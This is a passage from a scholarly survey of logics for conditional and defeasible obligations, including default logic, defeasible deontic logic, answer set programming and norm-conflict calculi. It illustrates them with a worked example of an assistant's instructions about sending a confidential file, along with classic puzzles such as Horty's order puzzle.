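For the same reason, the logic does not derive floating conclusions. When the siblings contradict each other about their parents' wills, each claim about who inherits from whom blocks another, so no rule that leads to "you will inherit half a million" is applicable. Horty wanted this result. But the logic also fails to derive that the man born in Holland with a Norwegian name is Dutch or Norwegian, which seemed a reasonable conclusion.

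The logic handles circular rules better than Horty's account, which needed a separate requirement of groundedness to exclude them. Each line of a proof must follow from earlier lines, so "if you ought to encrypt it, send it" and "if you ought to send it, encrypt it" prove nothing by themselves. The logic can't refute the two duties either, because refuting either one would first require refuting the other. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues note in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics* that a different account of failure, borrowed from logic programming, does allow the refutation.

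A theory without any proper scenario, such as the one with A by default and a stronger default from A to ¬A, is also less of a problem in defeasible logic. The logic leaves A undecided but doesn't make everything obligatory.

### Permissions

Van der Torre and Tan's update language could not process "you may send it". Suppose the manager's second instruction had been "if the auditor asks, you *may* send it". An obligation rule that overrode the ban would oblige the assistant to send it, when the instruction only permits sending. Governatori and colleagues make the same point about a sign that permits U-turns at a traffic light but does not require them.

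One remedy is a permission rule, a ⇒ₚ s. If it is superior to the ban, the assistant can prove Ps and refute both Os and O¬s. Permission rules never attack each other, so "you may send it" and "you may keep it" can both be proved.

A defeater for s with the premise a also blocks the ban. It need not be superior to the ban, as long as the ban is not superior to it. If a permission rule is used instead and neither it nor the ban is superior to the other, each blocks the other, so Ps is not provable.

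These are *strong* permissions, because an explicit norm grants them. An action is *weakly* permitted if we can refute its prohibition. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, another obliges emergency vehicles to enter, and neither rule outranks the other. An ambulance is then weakly permitted both to enter and to stay out. The assistant is in the same position if the ban and the auditor rule are unranked. I doubt a manager would want her to treat an unresolved conflict as freedom to choose.

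### What is owed after a breach

Governatori and colleagues write a ⊗ b for a duty to do a, with b as compensation if a is not done. Suppose the manager wants the assistant to report any improper disclosure, which we can call r. The ban then becomes

⇒ₒ ¬s ⊗ r.

This rule supports the obligation to report, Or, only if we have proved the obligation not to send, O¬s, and the assistant has not complied with it. If she sends the file unasked, she ought to report it. If the auditor asked for the file and the auditor rule is superior, we can't prove O¬s, so no duty to report arises. The operator therefore suits penalties and apologies, but it can't replace the encryption rule, since the assistant ought to encrypt the file whether or not she was wrong to send it.

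The exact definition is looser than this description, because it treats the first duty as unfulfilled whenever the facts don't include its fulfilment. If the facts leave open whether the file has been sent, the assistant already has a duty to report a disclosure. To prevent this, someone has to enter ¬s as a fact for as long as the file remains unsent. The problem is milder for a duty like paying an invoice, because a payment that isn't recorded usually hasn't been made.

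Governatori and colleagues give an example of a longer chain, a contract under which a customer must pay within seven days, failing that pay 5% interest, and failing that pay 10%. A customer who pays the 10% has broken two rules if the three obligations are written separately, but if they form a single chain she has complied, though to a lower degree than if she had paid on time.

That seems fair for a late payment, but less convincing for another of their examples, an Australian law that forbids lending without a licence. They write it as a prohibition followed by ⊗ and a civil penalty of 2,000 units. An unlicensed lender who pays the penalty would count as compliant, even though the same section of the law makes unlicensed lending punishable by prison.

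### When a conflict affects other conclusions

An unresolved conflict can affect other duties that depend on it. Suppose the ban and the auditor rule are unranked, and the manager has also said "if you ought to send the file, leave the server on" (Os ⇒ₒ k) and "switch the server off" (⇒ₒ ¬k). The logic described so far refutes Os, so the rule for leaving the server on is discarded. No other rule opposes switching it off, so we get O¬k. This is called *ambiguity blocking* because the uncertainty about sending the file does not carry over to the duty about the server.

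Under *ambiguity propagation*, the doubt also affects the obligation about the server. Antoniou and colleagues define a conclusion as *supported* if a chain of rules leads to it and no superior rule beats any step. In the propagating version, a rule can attack as soon as its premises have support, even if they can't be proved. The auditor rule gives Os support, so the rule for leaving the server on counts as an attack, and O¬k is no longer provable.

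In the non-deontic logic, Antoniou and colleagues show that everything provable with propagation is also provable with blocking, but not the reverse. They suggest propagation for cases where a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences. This advice is harder to apply to obligations, because proving fewer duties leaves more actions weakly permitted. With propagation, for example, the assistant may do as she likes with the server.

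A legal system may need both ambiguity blocking and ambiguity propagation. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) discusses a defendant whose responsibility remains unresolved. Under blocking he is not guilty, so a rule that compensates people who are not guilty entitles him to money. To avoid this result, the paper marks the premise "not guilty" in that rule as requiring a proof under propagation, while the reasoning about compensation can still use blocking. Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, extend this kind of marking to defeasible deontic logic and argue that criminal law needs both mechanisms.

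### The cost of computing the answer

Maher proves that an algorithm can compute all the consequences of a theory in O(N) time, where N is the number of symbols in the theory, so doubling the theory's size roughly doubles the running time. The result holds for finite propositional theories with an acyclic superiority relation. A rule with variables, such as "anyone who receives a file must log it", must first be written out for each person and file in a finite domain.

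The algorithm first rewrites the theory to remove defeaters and superiority, which enlarges it by at most a constant factor. It then deletes each proved premise from the rules that contain it and deletes any rule with a refuted premise. A rule with no premises left supports its conclusion. Since the algorithm deletes each occurrence of a premise at most once, its running time is linear in the size of the theory. In the first implementation, though, the rewriting made startup considerably slower.

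Governatori and colleagues adapt the method to obligations, permissions and ⊗, and their algorithm also runs in linear time. This makes it practical for the assistant to recompute all its conclusions whenever an instruction arrives or lapses through abrogation or annulment. By contrast, sceptical inference in default logic is co-NP-hard even when the facts and defaults are very simple in form, so no algorithm is fast in every case unless P = NP.

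Much of the speed comes from the restricted language. To decide whether q is obligatory, the algorithm only has to compare the rules for q with those for ¬q. It therefore cannot derive "do not email the file" from "do not send the file" unless someone writes a rule for it. The restriction helps in the gentle murder case, where "he ought to murder gently" cannot lead to "he ought to murder" because no rule has that conclusion.

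*Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a variant of defeasible logic designed for large rule sets. Inference takes linear time for propositional theories but exponential time for arbitrary theories, which can contain variables.

### Norms as constraints on answer sets

In answer set programming (ASP), a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the *answer sets*, the possible worlds that fit those rules. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) encodes an obligation as a constraint on these worlds. "If the auditor asks, send it" rules out every world in which the auditor asks and you don't send it. "If you send it, encrypt it" rules out every world in which you send it unencrypted.

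Gupta and colleagues encode obligations with exceptions using rules of the form "q if B and not q", where "not q" means that q cannot be proved. If other rules prove q, this rule has no effect. If they don't, B must be false, because otherwise the rule would derive q from the failure to derive q. To encode a ban on s, we let B be "¬s is not established" and let q be whatever lifts the ban.

If the auditor's request lifts the ban and she has asked, the only worlds left are those where the assistant sends the file encrypted. No separate planning rule is needed, because a world where the assistant sends the file already contains s. Gupta and colleagues also get a working program from an existing solver, which can print the reasons for each answer.

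But constraints only accept or reject worlds, so "she ought to send it" is never a conclusion. "It ought to be that if she sends it, she encrypts it" and "if she sends it, she ought to encrypt it" are encoded the same way, although the choice between them mattered a great deal in Chisholm's paradox.

Violations are a bigger problem. If the auditor's request is the only exception to the ban and an assistant sends the file unasked, the program has no answer set and can't derive her obligation to encrypt. Gupta and colleagues' example of a borrowed car has the same limitation. The borrower doesn't have to return the car if it is wrecked, but if he simply keeps it, the program has no answer set.

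The alternative is to let the violation lift the obligation, as in the Jones example. Once it is a fact that Jones stays at home, the only remaining world is the one where he also keeps quiet, which is correct. Before that, however, the program accepts two worlds, one where he goes and tells and one where he stays and keeps quiet, and it does not rank the first above the second. A solver seeking an acceptable plan could pick either, even though Jones ought to go.

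Gupta and colleagues mention a 2023 encoding by Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter that uses soft constraints to prioritize some worlds over others, the kind of ranking missing here. Answer set programming can also serve as the reasoning engine for defeasible deontic logic, as it does for a simulated robot arm in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026).

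## Which instruction wins: recency, specificity and rank

Default logic and defeasible logic can both settle the clash between the ban and the auditor rule, but only after someone has ranked the two rules. Lawyers have three traditional maxims for doing this:

- *Lex posterior*: the later norm prevails over the earlier one.
- *Lex specialis*: the more specific norm prevails over the more general one.
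- *Lex superior*: the norm from the higher authority prevails over the norm from the lower one.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) describes recency, specificity and rank as the usual heuristics in multi-agent systems, whose designers apply them repeatedly until no conflict is left.

The maxims can conflict. If the manager gives the auditor rule in January and writes "do not send the file" in March, recency favours the ban and specificity favours the auditor rule. If the director issued the ban and a clerk added the exception, rank favours the ban and specificity favours the exception. If on Monday the director forbids sending the file and on Tuesday the manager writes "send it", rank favours the ban and recency favours the manager's instruction.

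It is tempting to put the maxims themselves in order, for example by letting specificity decide where it can and recency decide the rest. But this can go round in a circle. Suppose the manager gives four instructions, in this order:

- Year-end rule: if the auditor asks at year-end, send the file.
- Friday rule: on Fridays, do not send it.
- Lawyer rule: if the lawyer asks, send it.
- New auditor rule: if the auditor asks, do not send it.

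On a Friday at year-end, both the auditor and the lawyer ask. Being more specific, the year-end rule beats the new auditor rule. The new auditor rule beats the lawyer rule, the lawyer rule beats the Friday rule, and the Friday rule beats the year-end rule, each because it came later. Defeasible logic does not allow such a cycle in its superiority relation, so someone would have to break it by hand.

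The ranking may also depend on the circumstances. *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* (Hansen 2007) mentions an officer in the field whose command may override a superior's because something unexpected has happened. Rintanen (1998) argues that because priorities come from different sources, it makes sense to study reasoning with an abstract ordering and leave its origin open. Most defeasible systems do this, which keeps the logic simple but leaves the harder task of ranking the instructions to whoever supplies the ordering.

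### From "do not send" to "send it"

The third change in the file example is a complete reversal. The manager has banned sending the file, and now she writes "send it".

In the ranked update system, the later instruction wins if we read the two in the order they arrived. The ban's links all have rank 1 and oppose the new instruction, so the links from keeping to sending get rank 2. The state now accepts "send it" and no longer accepts the ban. A further "do not send it" would get rank 3, so the manager can reverse her instruction any number of times.

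However, the links from the ban keep their rank of 1, so an assistant who obeys the new message still breaches a prima facie obligation. That seems right if the manager forgot about the ban, since the assistant should probably remind her, but wrong if she changed her mind, because the ban then no longer applies.

If we read the two instructions as a set, they are inconsistent and every conclusion follows. This may be tolerable for a contract, where two contradictory clauses point to a drafting error, but it is useless for instructions that arrive in an inbox.

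Default logic and defeasible logic do not resolve the conflict until the later rule has priority over the earlier one. A computer could assign these priorities from the message dates, and priorities based on recency alone can never form a cycle.

*Prioritized Imperatives and Normative Conflicts* (Ju and Liu 2011) develops an update semantics that uses the speaker's rank instead. In its example, a general orders a private to do A and B, a captain orders her to do B and C, and a colonel forbids A and C. In an older system without ranks, the private gets stuck as soon as the colonel forbids A, and no later order can get her out. Ju and Liu label each demand with its speaker, so a state can contain both the general's demand for A and the colonel's demand for not-A, as long as one speaker outranks the other. For each action, the private follows the highest-ranking speaker who has mentioned it,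 so she does A and B but not C.

Rank cannot settle the conflict when a manager reverses her own instruction, since she does not outrank herself. Ju and Liu also count a conflict as unresolvable if the speakers have equal or incomparable ranks. Under their test, some instructions conflict that many people would consider compatible. "Close the door or the window" conflicts with "close the window", because the first leaves the agent free to close only the door. But someone who gives the first instruction and then the second is hardly contradicting herself, since she is only narrowing the choice.

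### A general ban after a specific exception

The case is harder when the auditor rule comes first and the ban later. If the auditor asks, the ranked system leaves sending tied with keeping.

Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, relies on specificity alone. On Parent's definition, one obligation overrides another if three conditions hold:

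1. What they require cannot both be done, given the fixed facts about the domain.
2. The overriding obligation has a strictly more specific condition.
3. That condition is compatible with complying with the other obligation.

Condition 3 keeps contrary-to-duty obligations from overriding the norms they presuppose. For example, "if you kill, kill gently" does not override "do not kill", because it applies only to people who have already broken that ban.

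Under this definition, the auditor rule overrides the ban, whichever came first. When Parent ranks worlds by how good they are, sending the file at the auditor's request does not breach the ban. A world where this happens is as good as one where nobody asks and the file stays put, so the ranking gives no reason to think that the auditor ought not to ask. Horty had doubted that a semantics based on ranking worlds could achieve this. In his example, you ought not to eat with your fingers unless you are served asparagus, and you ought to put your napkin on your lap. Being served asparagus should suspend the rule about fingers but not the one about napkins, and it should not itself become forbidden. Parent uses a second ordering, which ranks worlds by how normal they are, to keep the general rule about fingers from disappearing.

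The drawback is that the manager cannot cancel an exception by issuing a general ban, however late she issues it. Even the instruction "if the auditor asks, do not send it" would not override the old auditor rule, because both have the same condition. She would have to withdraw the old rule.

### The order puzzle

Rank may look like the easiest of the three maxims to apply, but a puzzle devised by Horty shows that logicians disagree about what it implies. Corporal O'Reilly is subject to three officers, whose orders Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) quote in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*. From the lowest rank to the highest, they are:

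- The Captain, who does not like to be cold: during the winter, turn the heat on.
- The Major, who wants to save energy: during the winter, do not open the window.
- The Colonel, who does not like to be too warm: whenever the heat is on, open the window.

It is winter and the heat is off. The Colonel's order applies only if O'Reilly obeys the Captain, in which case he must disobey either the Major or the Colonel. Under each of the three possible verdicts, he disobeys a different officer.

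| Method | Verdict | Order sacrificed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Heat on, window closed | The Colonel's |
| Brewka and Eiter; Horty | Heat on, window open | The Major's |
| Hansen | Window closed, no duty to turn the heat on | The Captain's |

The greedy method repeatedly applies the strongest order whose condition holds, as long as this causes no contradiction. At the start, the Colonel's order does not apply, so the Major's goes first and the Captain's second. By the time the Colonel's order applies, it contradicts the Major's, so the method drops it. Gerhard Brewka's prioritised default logic, which *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) reviews, applies defaults in this way.

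This verdict breaks the highest officer's order, and neither Horty nor Hansen accepts it. Defeasible deontic logic shows that it also makes a poor plan. Suppose the premise of the Colonel's rule is the fact that the heat is on. O'Reilly then starts with duties to turn the heat on and to keep the window closed. Once he turns the heat on, the Colonel's rule applies and overrides the Major's, so he ought to open the window. If the premise is instead the *duty* to turn the heat on, he ought to open the window from the start.

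Brewka and Thomas Eiter later proposed a method that starts with a guess at the final result. It takes all the orders that would apply if the guess were right, deletes their conditions and applies them from strongest to weakest. The guess is accepted if this produces the same result. If the guess is "heat on, window open", all three orders apply. The Colonel's order opens the window, the Major's is skipped because it conflicts with the Colonel's, and the Captain's turns the heat on, which confirms the guess. The guess "heat on, window closed" fails because the same three orders apply and again open the window. *A Framework for Compiling Preferences in Logic Programs* points out that, because the conditions are deleted, the method ignores how a rule came to apply when it checks that stronger rules go first. The Colonel's order can therefore take precedence even though it depends on the Captain's.

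Horty's definitions give the same result, since the Colonel's order defeats the Major's in any scenario where O'Reilly relies on the Captain's. In a passage Hansen quotes, Horty defends this result by arguing that O'Reilly faces a court martial if he disobeys an order without an acceptable excuse. The only acceptable excuse is that obeying the order would have meant disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If O'Reilly turns the heat on and opens the window, he disobeys only the Major, and he can cite the Colonel's order as his excuse.

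Hansen accepts the principle but thinks Horty applies it to the wrong moment. While the heat is still off, O'Reilly can obey the Major without disobeying the Colonel. Their orders clash only after he has obeyed the Captain, and obeying the lowest officer should not force him to break a higher officer's order. Hansen therefore starts with the highest-ranked order and adds each lower one only if O'Reilly can still avoid violating any of the selected orders. He can avoid violating both the Colonel's and the Major's by leaving the heat off. Adding the Captain's order would make a violation certain, so Hansen drops it. Under most of Hansen's eight definitions of "ought", O'Reilly then has no duty either way about the heat, but two imply that he ought to leave it off.

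Horty's test does not favour his own verdict over Hansen's. Having the heat on with the window closed would mean disobeying the Colonel, so O'Reilly has an excuse for disobeying the Major if the heat is on, and for disobeying the Captain if the window is closed. The test excludes only the greedy verdict, under which he disobeys the Colonel and has no excuse because nobody outranks the Colonel. If rank has to decide between the other two verdicts, it is better to disobey the Captain than the Major.

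Hansen's own example makes his verdict more intuitive. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink, your best friend asks you to drive if you go to the party, and an acquaintance asks you to have a drink there. You rank their wishes in that order, and you go to the party. On the Brewka–Eiter method, you ought to drink and not drive, but most people would surely say that you should drive and turn down the drink.

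The file example has the same structure if the auditor rule ranks highest, the ban ranks second, and a junior colleague says "get the auditor to ask". Horty's definitions imply that the assistant ought to prompt the request and then send the file, while Hansen's imply that she ought to keep the file and ignore the colleague. Hansen is right about this case, because someone with no authority to lift the ban should not be able to get around it by triggering an exception. The methods differ only over whether the agent should bring about the condition, so they all agree if the auditor has already asked or the heat in O'Reilly's room is already on.

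Hansen has two further objections to the Brewka–Eiter method, which also apply to Horty's. First, adding the weakest order cancels a stronger one, because O'Reilly would have to keep the window closed without the Captain's order. Second, the method can fail to find any solution. Suppose a doctor tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, your friends ask you to go out without a scarf, and your aunt would like a letter, again in descending order of importance. No guess confirms itself, so everything becomes trivially obligatory. Hansen's method drops the friends' request and keeps the other two.

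Liao and colleagues trace the difference between the greedy and Brewka–Eiter verdicts to how each method measures the strength of a chain of orders. The argument for opening the window has two steps, the first from the Captain and the second from the Colonel. If a chain is as strong as its weakest link, this argument has only the Captain's strength and loses to the Major's order, which is the greedy verdict. If only the last link counts, the argument has the Colonel's strength and wins, which is the Brewka–Eiter verdict. They prove that these two measures reproduce the two methods whenever no two norms have the same priority. Neither measure yields Hansen's verdict, which requires them to reject every argument that uses an order outside the set Hansen selects, even if nothing contradicts the argument's conclusion.

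They also mention the possible reply that the Colonel's order implies the heat should be off when the window is closed. This would bring the Colonel into direct conflict with the Captain and support Hansen. Liao and colleagues set this reply aside because normative systems usually work only with explicitly issued norms.

### A calculus for norm conflicts

The 2024 calculus by Olson and colleagues deals with a stream of instructions from one person, who may add exceptions or change her mind. It separates what she has *said* from what the listener should take her to want. Each statement has a behaviour, a condition and a time, and marks the behaviour as obligatory, forbidden or optional. The calculus finds conflicts by *inheritance*, which means passing a statement's verdict on to more general or more specific behaviours:

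- Obligations pass upwards. If you must email the file, you must send it.
- Prohibitions pass downwards. If you must not send the file, you must not email it.
- If sending the file is optional, anything more general is not forbidden and anything more specific is not obligatory.

Each of these inferences is a default rule, which a later contradictory statement can block. For example, suppose the manager says "do not send the file" and then "email it". The assistant must email the file but still must not post it, because the new instruction only makes an exception for email. If the manager gives the instructions in the reverse order, the ban completely cancels the instruction to email.

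Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems about pairs of statements that concern the same behaviour, a general behaviour and a more specific one, or two overlapping behaviours. Whenever inheritance produces a real contradiction, the later statement wins. They argue that the other cases involve no conflict. "Send the file" and "do not email it" are compatible in either order, because a duty to send does not pass down to each way of sending. Other authors would say that emailing is forbidden because the more specific instruction wins, but Olson and colleagues call that maxim a red herring.

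This conclusion holds for pairs like "send" and "email", where one *behaviour* is more specific than the other, but not for the auditor rule, which differs from the ban in its *condition*. The auditor rule and the ban do contradict each other, and the maxims lead to different results. The table shows what three of the systems imply once the auditor has asked.

| System | Ban first, then auditor rule | Auditor rule first, then ban |
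|---|---|---|
| Ranked updates, read in order | Send | Tie |
| Parent's definition of overriding | Send | Send |
| Olson and colleagues' calculus | Send | Do not send |

In the calculus, the later statement wins because the axioms let only later statements block an inference. The theorems show that the axioms do this consistently, but they are not evidence that recency is the right maxim. In the right-hand column, the answer depends on whether the manager meant to withdraw the exception, and none of the three systems includes that information.

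The calculus also misses some conflicts because it compares statements in pairs. If the manager forbids emailing, posting and hand delivery one by one and then says "send the file", no two of her statements contradict each other, but together they leave the assistant with a duty she cannot fulfil.

So far the evidence for the calculus consists of proofs. In the 2024 paper, Olson and colleagues say that they are implementing it in Companion, a cognitive architecture meant to follow its users' norms as the users change them. The calculus does not yet cover rank, because all the statements come from a single source, and Olson and colleagues leave merging the norms of different people and institutions to future work. Unlike earlier multi-agent systems, which remove conflicts by rewriting the norms themselves, the calculus does not require anyone to keep track of a long chain of edits.

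A more serious problem is that the axioms have no counterpart to Parent's condition 3. Suppose that after her ban the manager adds, "if you send the file, send it encrypted". Sending it encrypted is a way of sending it, so an obligation to send it encrypted implies an obligation to send it. Once the assistant has sent the file, the calculus therefore implies that she ought to send it and that the ban does not apply, even though the second instruction was about how to limit the damage.

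## Telling a violation from an exception

Suppose two assistants each sent the confidential file. One sent it because the auditor asked, so the auditor rule cancelled the ban and she did nothing wrong. The other sent it when nobody had asked, and so broke the ban. Anyone who checks compliance has to tell these two cases apart, even though the act is the same.

In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, Van der Torre and Tan call this the diagnostic problem. They illustrate it with three rules based on Prakken and Sergot's regulations for holiday cottages:

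- The fence ban: there should be no fence around the cottage.
- The cliff rule: if the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white fence.
- The colour rule: if there is a fence, it should be white.

An inspector finds a white fence. If there is a cliff, the cliff rule *cancels* the fence ban, and the owner has done what she should. If there is no cliff, the colour rule only *overshadows* the fence ban. The ban no longer helps her choose a paint, because the fence is already there, but it is still in force, so she may have to pay a penalty.

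The cliff rule and the colour rule are hard to tell apart because each covers only some of the cases that the fence ban covers and requires something that the ban forbids. If that were enough for one rule to override another, the colour rule would excuse anyone who put up a white fence.

Van der Torre and Tan treat behaviour that goes against a rule as a violation unless a more specific, overriding obligation applies. They want to give criminals as few opportunities as possible to pass off a crime as an exception. Under this approach, whoever built the fence must prove that an exception applies. That burden of proof is more suitable for a planning office than for a criminal court.

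### Why one ranking is not enough

With a single ranking of worlds from better to worse, we have to decide where to put the world with a cliff and a white fence.

If the world with a cliff and a white fence ranks below the best worlds, so does every world with a cliff, and the cliff itself counts as a departure from the ideal. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception, and the auditor's request caused the same problem in the dyadic logic. If the world with a cliff and a white fence is instead one of the best, "there should be no fence" is no longer true, because some of the best worlds contain a fence. Parent calls this loss of the general rule a drowning effect, a term logicians also use when an obligation disappears because someone has broken it.

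Van der Torre and Tan avoid the choice by keeping separate orderings for ideality and normality. The cliff rule makes worlds with a cliff exceptional, while the colour rule only ranks some fences above others. The three rules together produce this order:

| Situation | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cliff (normal) | No fence | White fence | Fence of another colour |
| Cliff (exceptional) | White fence | No fence | Fence of another colour |

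### What the agent controls

To get from these orderings to a verdict, Van der Torre and Tan distinguish *parameters*, which the agent cannot control, from *decision variables*, which she can. The cliff is a parameter, whereas the fence and its colour are decision variables. A violation has occurred if every most normal world that is still possible has a better alternative that meets three conditions:

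1. It is no longer possible.
2. It is at least as normal.
3. It has the same parameters.

If the inspector has found a white fence and knows nothing about a cliff, the most normal worlds still possible have no cliff. A cottage with no cliff and no fence is better and equally normal, so the owner has violated the ban. If the inspector then notices a cliff, he may compare the cottage only with others next to a cliff. A cottage there without a fence would be worse, so there is no violation.

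Without the condition on parameters, the test would compare the fenced cottage by the cliff with an unfenced one on flat ground. The unfenced cottage is better and more normal, so the owner would be at fault for having a cliff next to her cottage.

In the file example, the auditor's request is a parameter if the assistant can only wait for it, but a decision variable if she can get the auditor to ask. In the second case, sending the file counts as a violation even after a request, because a world with no request and no disclosure would have been better. This seems right if the assistant prompted the request to get around the ban. But sending the file also counts as a violation under this test if she could have prompted the auditor but didn't, and the auditor asked anyway. To distinguish these cases, the model would have to record the prompting as a separate act.

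### Counting the rules that a world breaks

Another approach builds the exceptions into the ranking. Delgrande, in *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference* (2020), asks what the best attainable outcome is, given a set of rules and some facts. One world is at least as good as another if every rule broken in it is also broken in the other. A rule whose condition is false counts as unbroken, so under the rule "if it rains, carry an umbrella", a dry day without an umbrella is as good as a rainy day with one.

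A broken rule does not count against a world if a more specific rule with a contradictory conclusion applies there. Delgrande gives the example of a first-aider who should give water to anyone who is overheated, but not to someone with reduced consciousness, who might inhale it. If she withholds water from an overheated patient who is barely conscious, she breaks the first rule, but this does not count against her.

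An exception to a norm therefore need not be bad, although an exception to a generalization is unusual. Take the rules "do not eat with your hands" and "if you are eating pizza, eat with your hands". In Delgrande's ranking, eating pizza by hand is exactly as good as eating something else with cutlery. If the sentences instead describe what people *normally* do, most systems rank eating pizza by hand as less normal than eating something else with cutlery.

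Delgrande proves that a purely syntactic method gives the same results. The method adds to each rule the condition that no overriding rule applies, then finds the largest sets of rewritten rules consistent with the facts. The ban on sending the file becomes "if the auditor does not ask, do not send it", the same repair we made by hand to Willer's ordering source. Deciding whether an outcome follows is Π₂ᵖ-complete, about as hard as sceptical reasoning in default logic.

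The rewriting has the same drawback as the repair by hand. Until the assistant learns that the auditor has not asked, she has no plain duty to keep the file. Delgrande says in his introduction that if all we know is that someone is eating out on a Thursday, it is best for them not to eat with their hands. His definitions give this result only if we also know that they are not eating pizza.

The colour rule causes a more serious problem. Delgrande's definition of overriding uses only the two features that the cliff rule and the colour rule share. If we write the colour rule as "if there is a fence, there should be a white fence", it contradicts the fence ban and has a narrower condition, so it overrides the ban wherever there is a fence. The ban then counts against no world, and a white fence on flat ground is as good as no fence. Delgrande avoids this in the gentle murder case by writing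 "if you murder, be gentle", whose conclusion does not by itself contradict "do not murder". Whether the definition finds a violation or an exception therefore depends on how the rule is phrased.

### Adding a ranking for normality

Parent's two-tiered semantics, published in April 2026, adopts Delgrande's ranking but lets one rule override another only if the first rule's condition is compatible with obeying the second. Nobody can obey the fence ban while there is a fence, so the colour rule cannot override the ban, however we phrase it. The cliff rule can still override the ban because its condition is compatible with having no fence.

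The extra condition has a drawback that Parent does not discuss. Delgrande writes a permission such as "if the auditor asks, you may send the file" as the rule "if the auditor asks and you send it, send it". Nobody can break this rule, but it can override the ban. Under Parent's definition, the rule cannot override the ban, because its condition includes sending the file, which is incompatible with obeying the ban. Parent does not cover permissions that work as exceptions, leaving them for future work.

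The second tier ranks worlds by normality, using a separate list of statements such as "normally, the auditor does not ask". On Parent's definition, x ought to be the case given y when at least one of the most normal y-worlds has x and is not equalled or bettered by any of those without x.

In the most normal worlds where the assistant sends the file, and in the most normal worlds where it doesn't, nobody has asked for the file. Keeping the file is better in such worlds, so the ban on sending it holds. The auditor's request is not forbidden, because a world where she asks and the assistant sends the file encrypted is as good as any where nobody asks. The semantics therefore avoids both the drowning effect and the fallacy of the prohibited exception. It also implies that if the auditor asks, the assistant ought to send the file and encrypt it.

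Parent proves two general results about specificity:

- If no rule overrides an obligation, it continues to hold when we add any further condition under which the agent can still comply.
- If some rules do override it, the general obligation still holds, provided that their conditions are normally false and that people do not always comply in the most normal worlds anyway.

Parent also connects this approach with systems that work directly on a list of norms. If we drop the normality statements and return to the usual definition in terms of best worlds, we get the same obligations as in a version of input/output logic, which uses rules to derive obligations from facts.

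The second result depends on the statement that exceptions are unusual, in this case "normally, the auditor does not ask". If the auditor asked for the file every day, that statement would be false, and without it the ban drowns again. But how often an exception occurs seems irrelevant to whether the general rule is in force.

In Parent's logic, the general obligation "do not send the file" holds whatever the facts are, even after the auditor has asked for the file. If a compliance checker reported a violation whenever the logic implied "do not send" and the file had been sent, it would report both assistants. It should instead check which rules count as broken in the actual world. The ban is among them only for the assistant nobody asked.

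### What each system concludes about the two assistants

The same test applies to the systems from earlier sections. Suppose the auditor rule has priority over the ban, and the file has been sent but can still be encrypted. The table shows what the assistant ought to do under each system, calculated from that system's definitions.

| System | Nobody asked | The auditor asked |
|---|---|---|
| Horty's default theory | Send, encrypt | Send, encrypt |
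| Defeasible deontic logic | Do not send, encrypt | Send, encrypt |
| Willer's basic rule | Send, encrypt | Send, encrypt |
| Willer's revised rule | Do not send, encrypt | Send, encrypt |

Under Horty's theory and Willer's basic rule, which takes the facts as given, we cannot distinguish the two assistants by their obligations. In both systems, "send" follows because the file has been sent.

The information is still available in Horty's theory. The ban is conflicted in both cases, because its conclusion contradicts the facts. But it is *defeated* only if the auditor has asked, because asking triggers a stronger opposing rule. We could therefore say that someone has violated a rule if the rule is triggered, its conclusion contradicts the facts, and no stronger rule defeats it.

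Willer defines violation separately from "ought". An obligation is violated in a state if some proposition in the ordering source is false in every world that is still open. If the source contains "do not send", both assistants have violated it. If it contains "if the auditor does not ask, do not send", only the assistant whom nobody asked has violated it. If nobody knows whether the auditor asked, there is no violation under this definition, whereas defeasible deontic logic and Van der Torre and Tan's test both assume that she did not ask.

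### Willer's case against default-based accounts

In a footnote, Willer objects to modelling broken obligations on generalizations with exceptions. We stop concluding that Tweety flies when we learn that he is a penguin, because penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly. If a logic drops "do not send the file" in the same way once the file has been sent, it treats the breach as a case to which the ban does not apply. But a norm that does not apply cannot be violated, so Willer concludes that reasoning about contrary-to-duty obligations can hardly be reasoning with defeasible generalizations. He names Horty and Nute among those inspired by defeasible reasoning, and leaves a detailed comparison to another paper.

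The objection is sound against any theory in which breaking a norm is enough to remove it. Horty's theory does this at the level of obligations, and Parent mentions that some nonmonotonic systems from the 1990s do too. The best reply to Willer is that a defeasible theory can allow exceptions without treating violations as exceptions. In defeasible deontic logic, only an opposing rule or a given statement about what is obligatory or permitted can defeat a rule. A contrary fact cannot, so the ban remains a conclusion after the assistant has broken it. Parent's definition of overriding likewise prevents a contrary-to-duty rule from cancelling the norm it presupposes.

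Generalizations also have more in common with norms than the objection suggests. Won gives the example of a campus bookstore that is normally busy in the afternoon. When you find it empty, you drop the expectation "presumably it is busy" but keep the generalization "normally it is busy". A broken norm can likewise remain after the agent stops using it to decide what to do next.

Willer's basic rule also loses the broken obligation, so he had to revise it. Won doubts that the revised rule can deal with exceptions. In her example, Jones ought to help his neighbours, but if he has the flu he ought not to, and he has the flu. She claims no state updated with these sentences accepts "Jones ought not to help". This seems wrong, because the auditor's request has the same structure. Once the auditor rule had priority, Willer's state accepted "do not send" before the request and "send" after it. The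 revised rule gives the same answers while it remains open whether the assistant will send the file.

A defeasible theory that keeps broken obligations can run into conflicts because of them. Suppose defeasible deontic logic has three rules for Jones: he ought to go, if he ought to go he ought to tell his neighbours, and if he does not go he ought not to tell them. When he stays at home, the logic still proves that he ought to go, so the rule for telling them still applies and conflicts with the rule against it. The logic can prove neither conclusion unless someone ranks the rule against telling them higher. Willer's system needs no such ranking, because Jones's staying at home removes the worlds that supported telling them.

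### The pragmatic oddity

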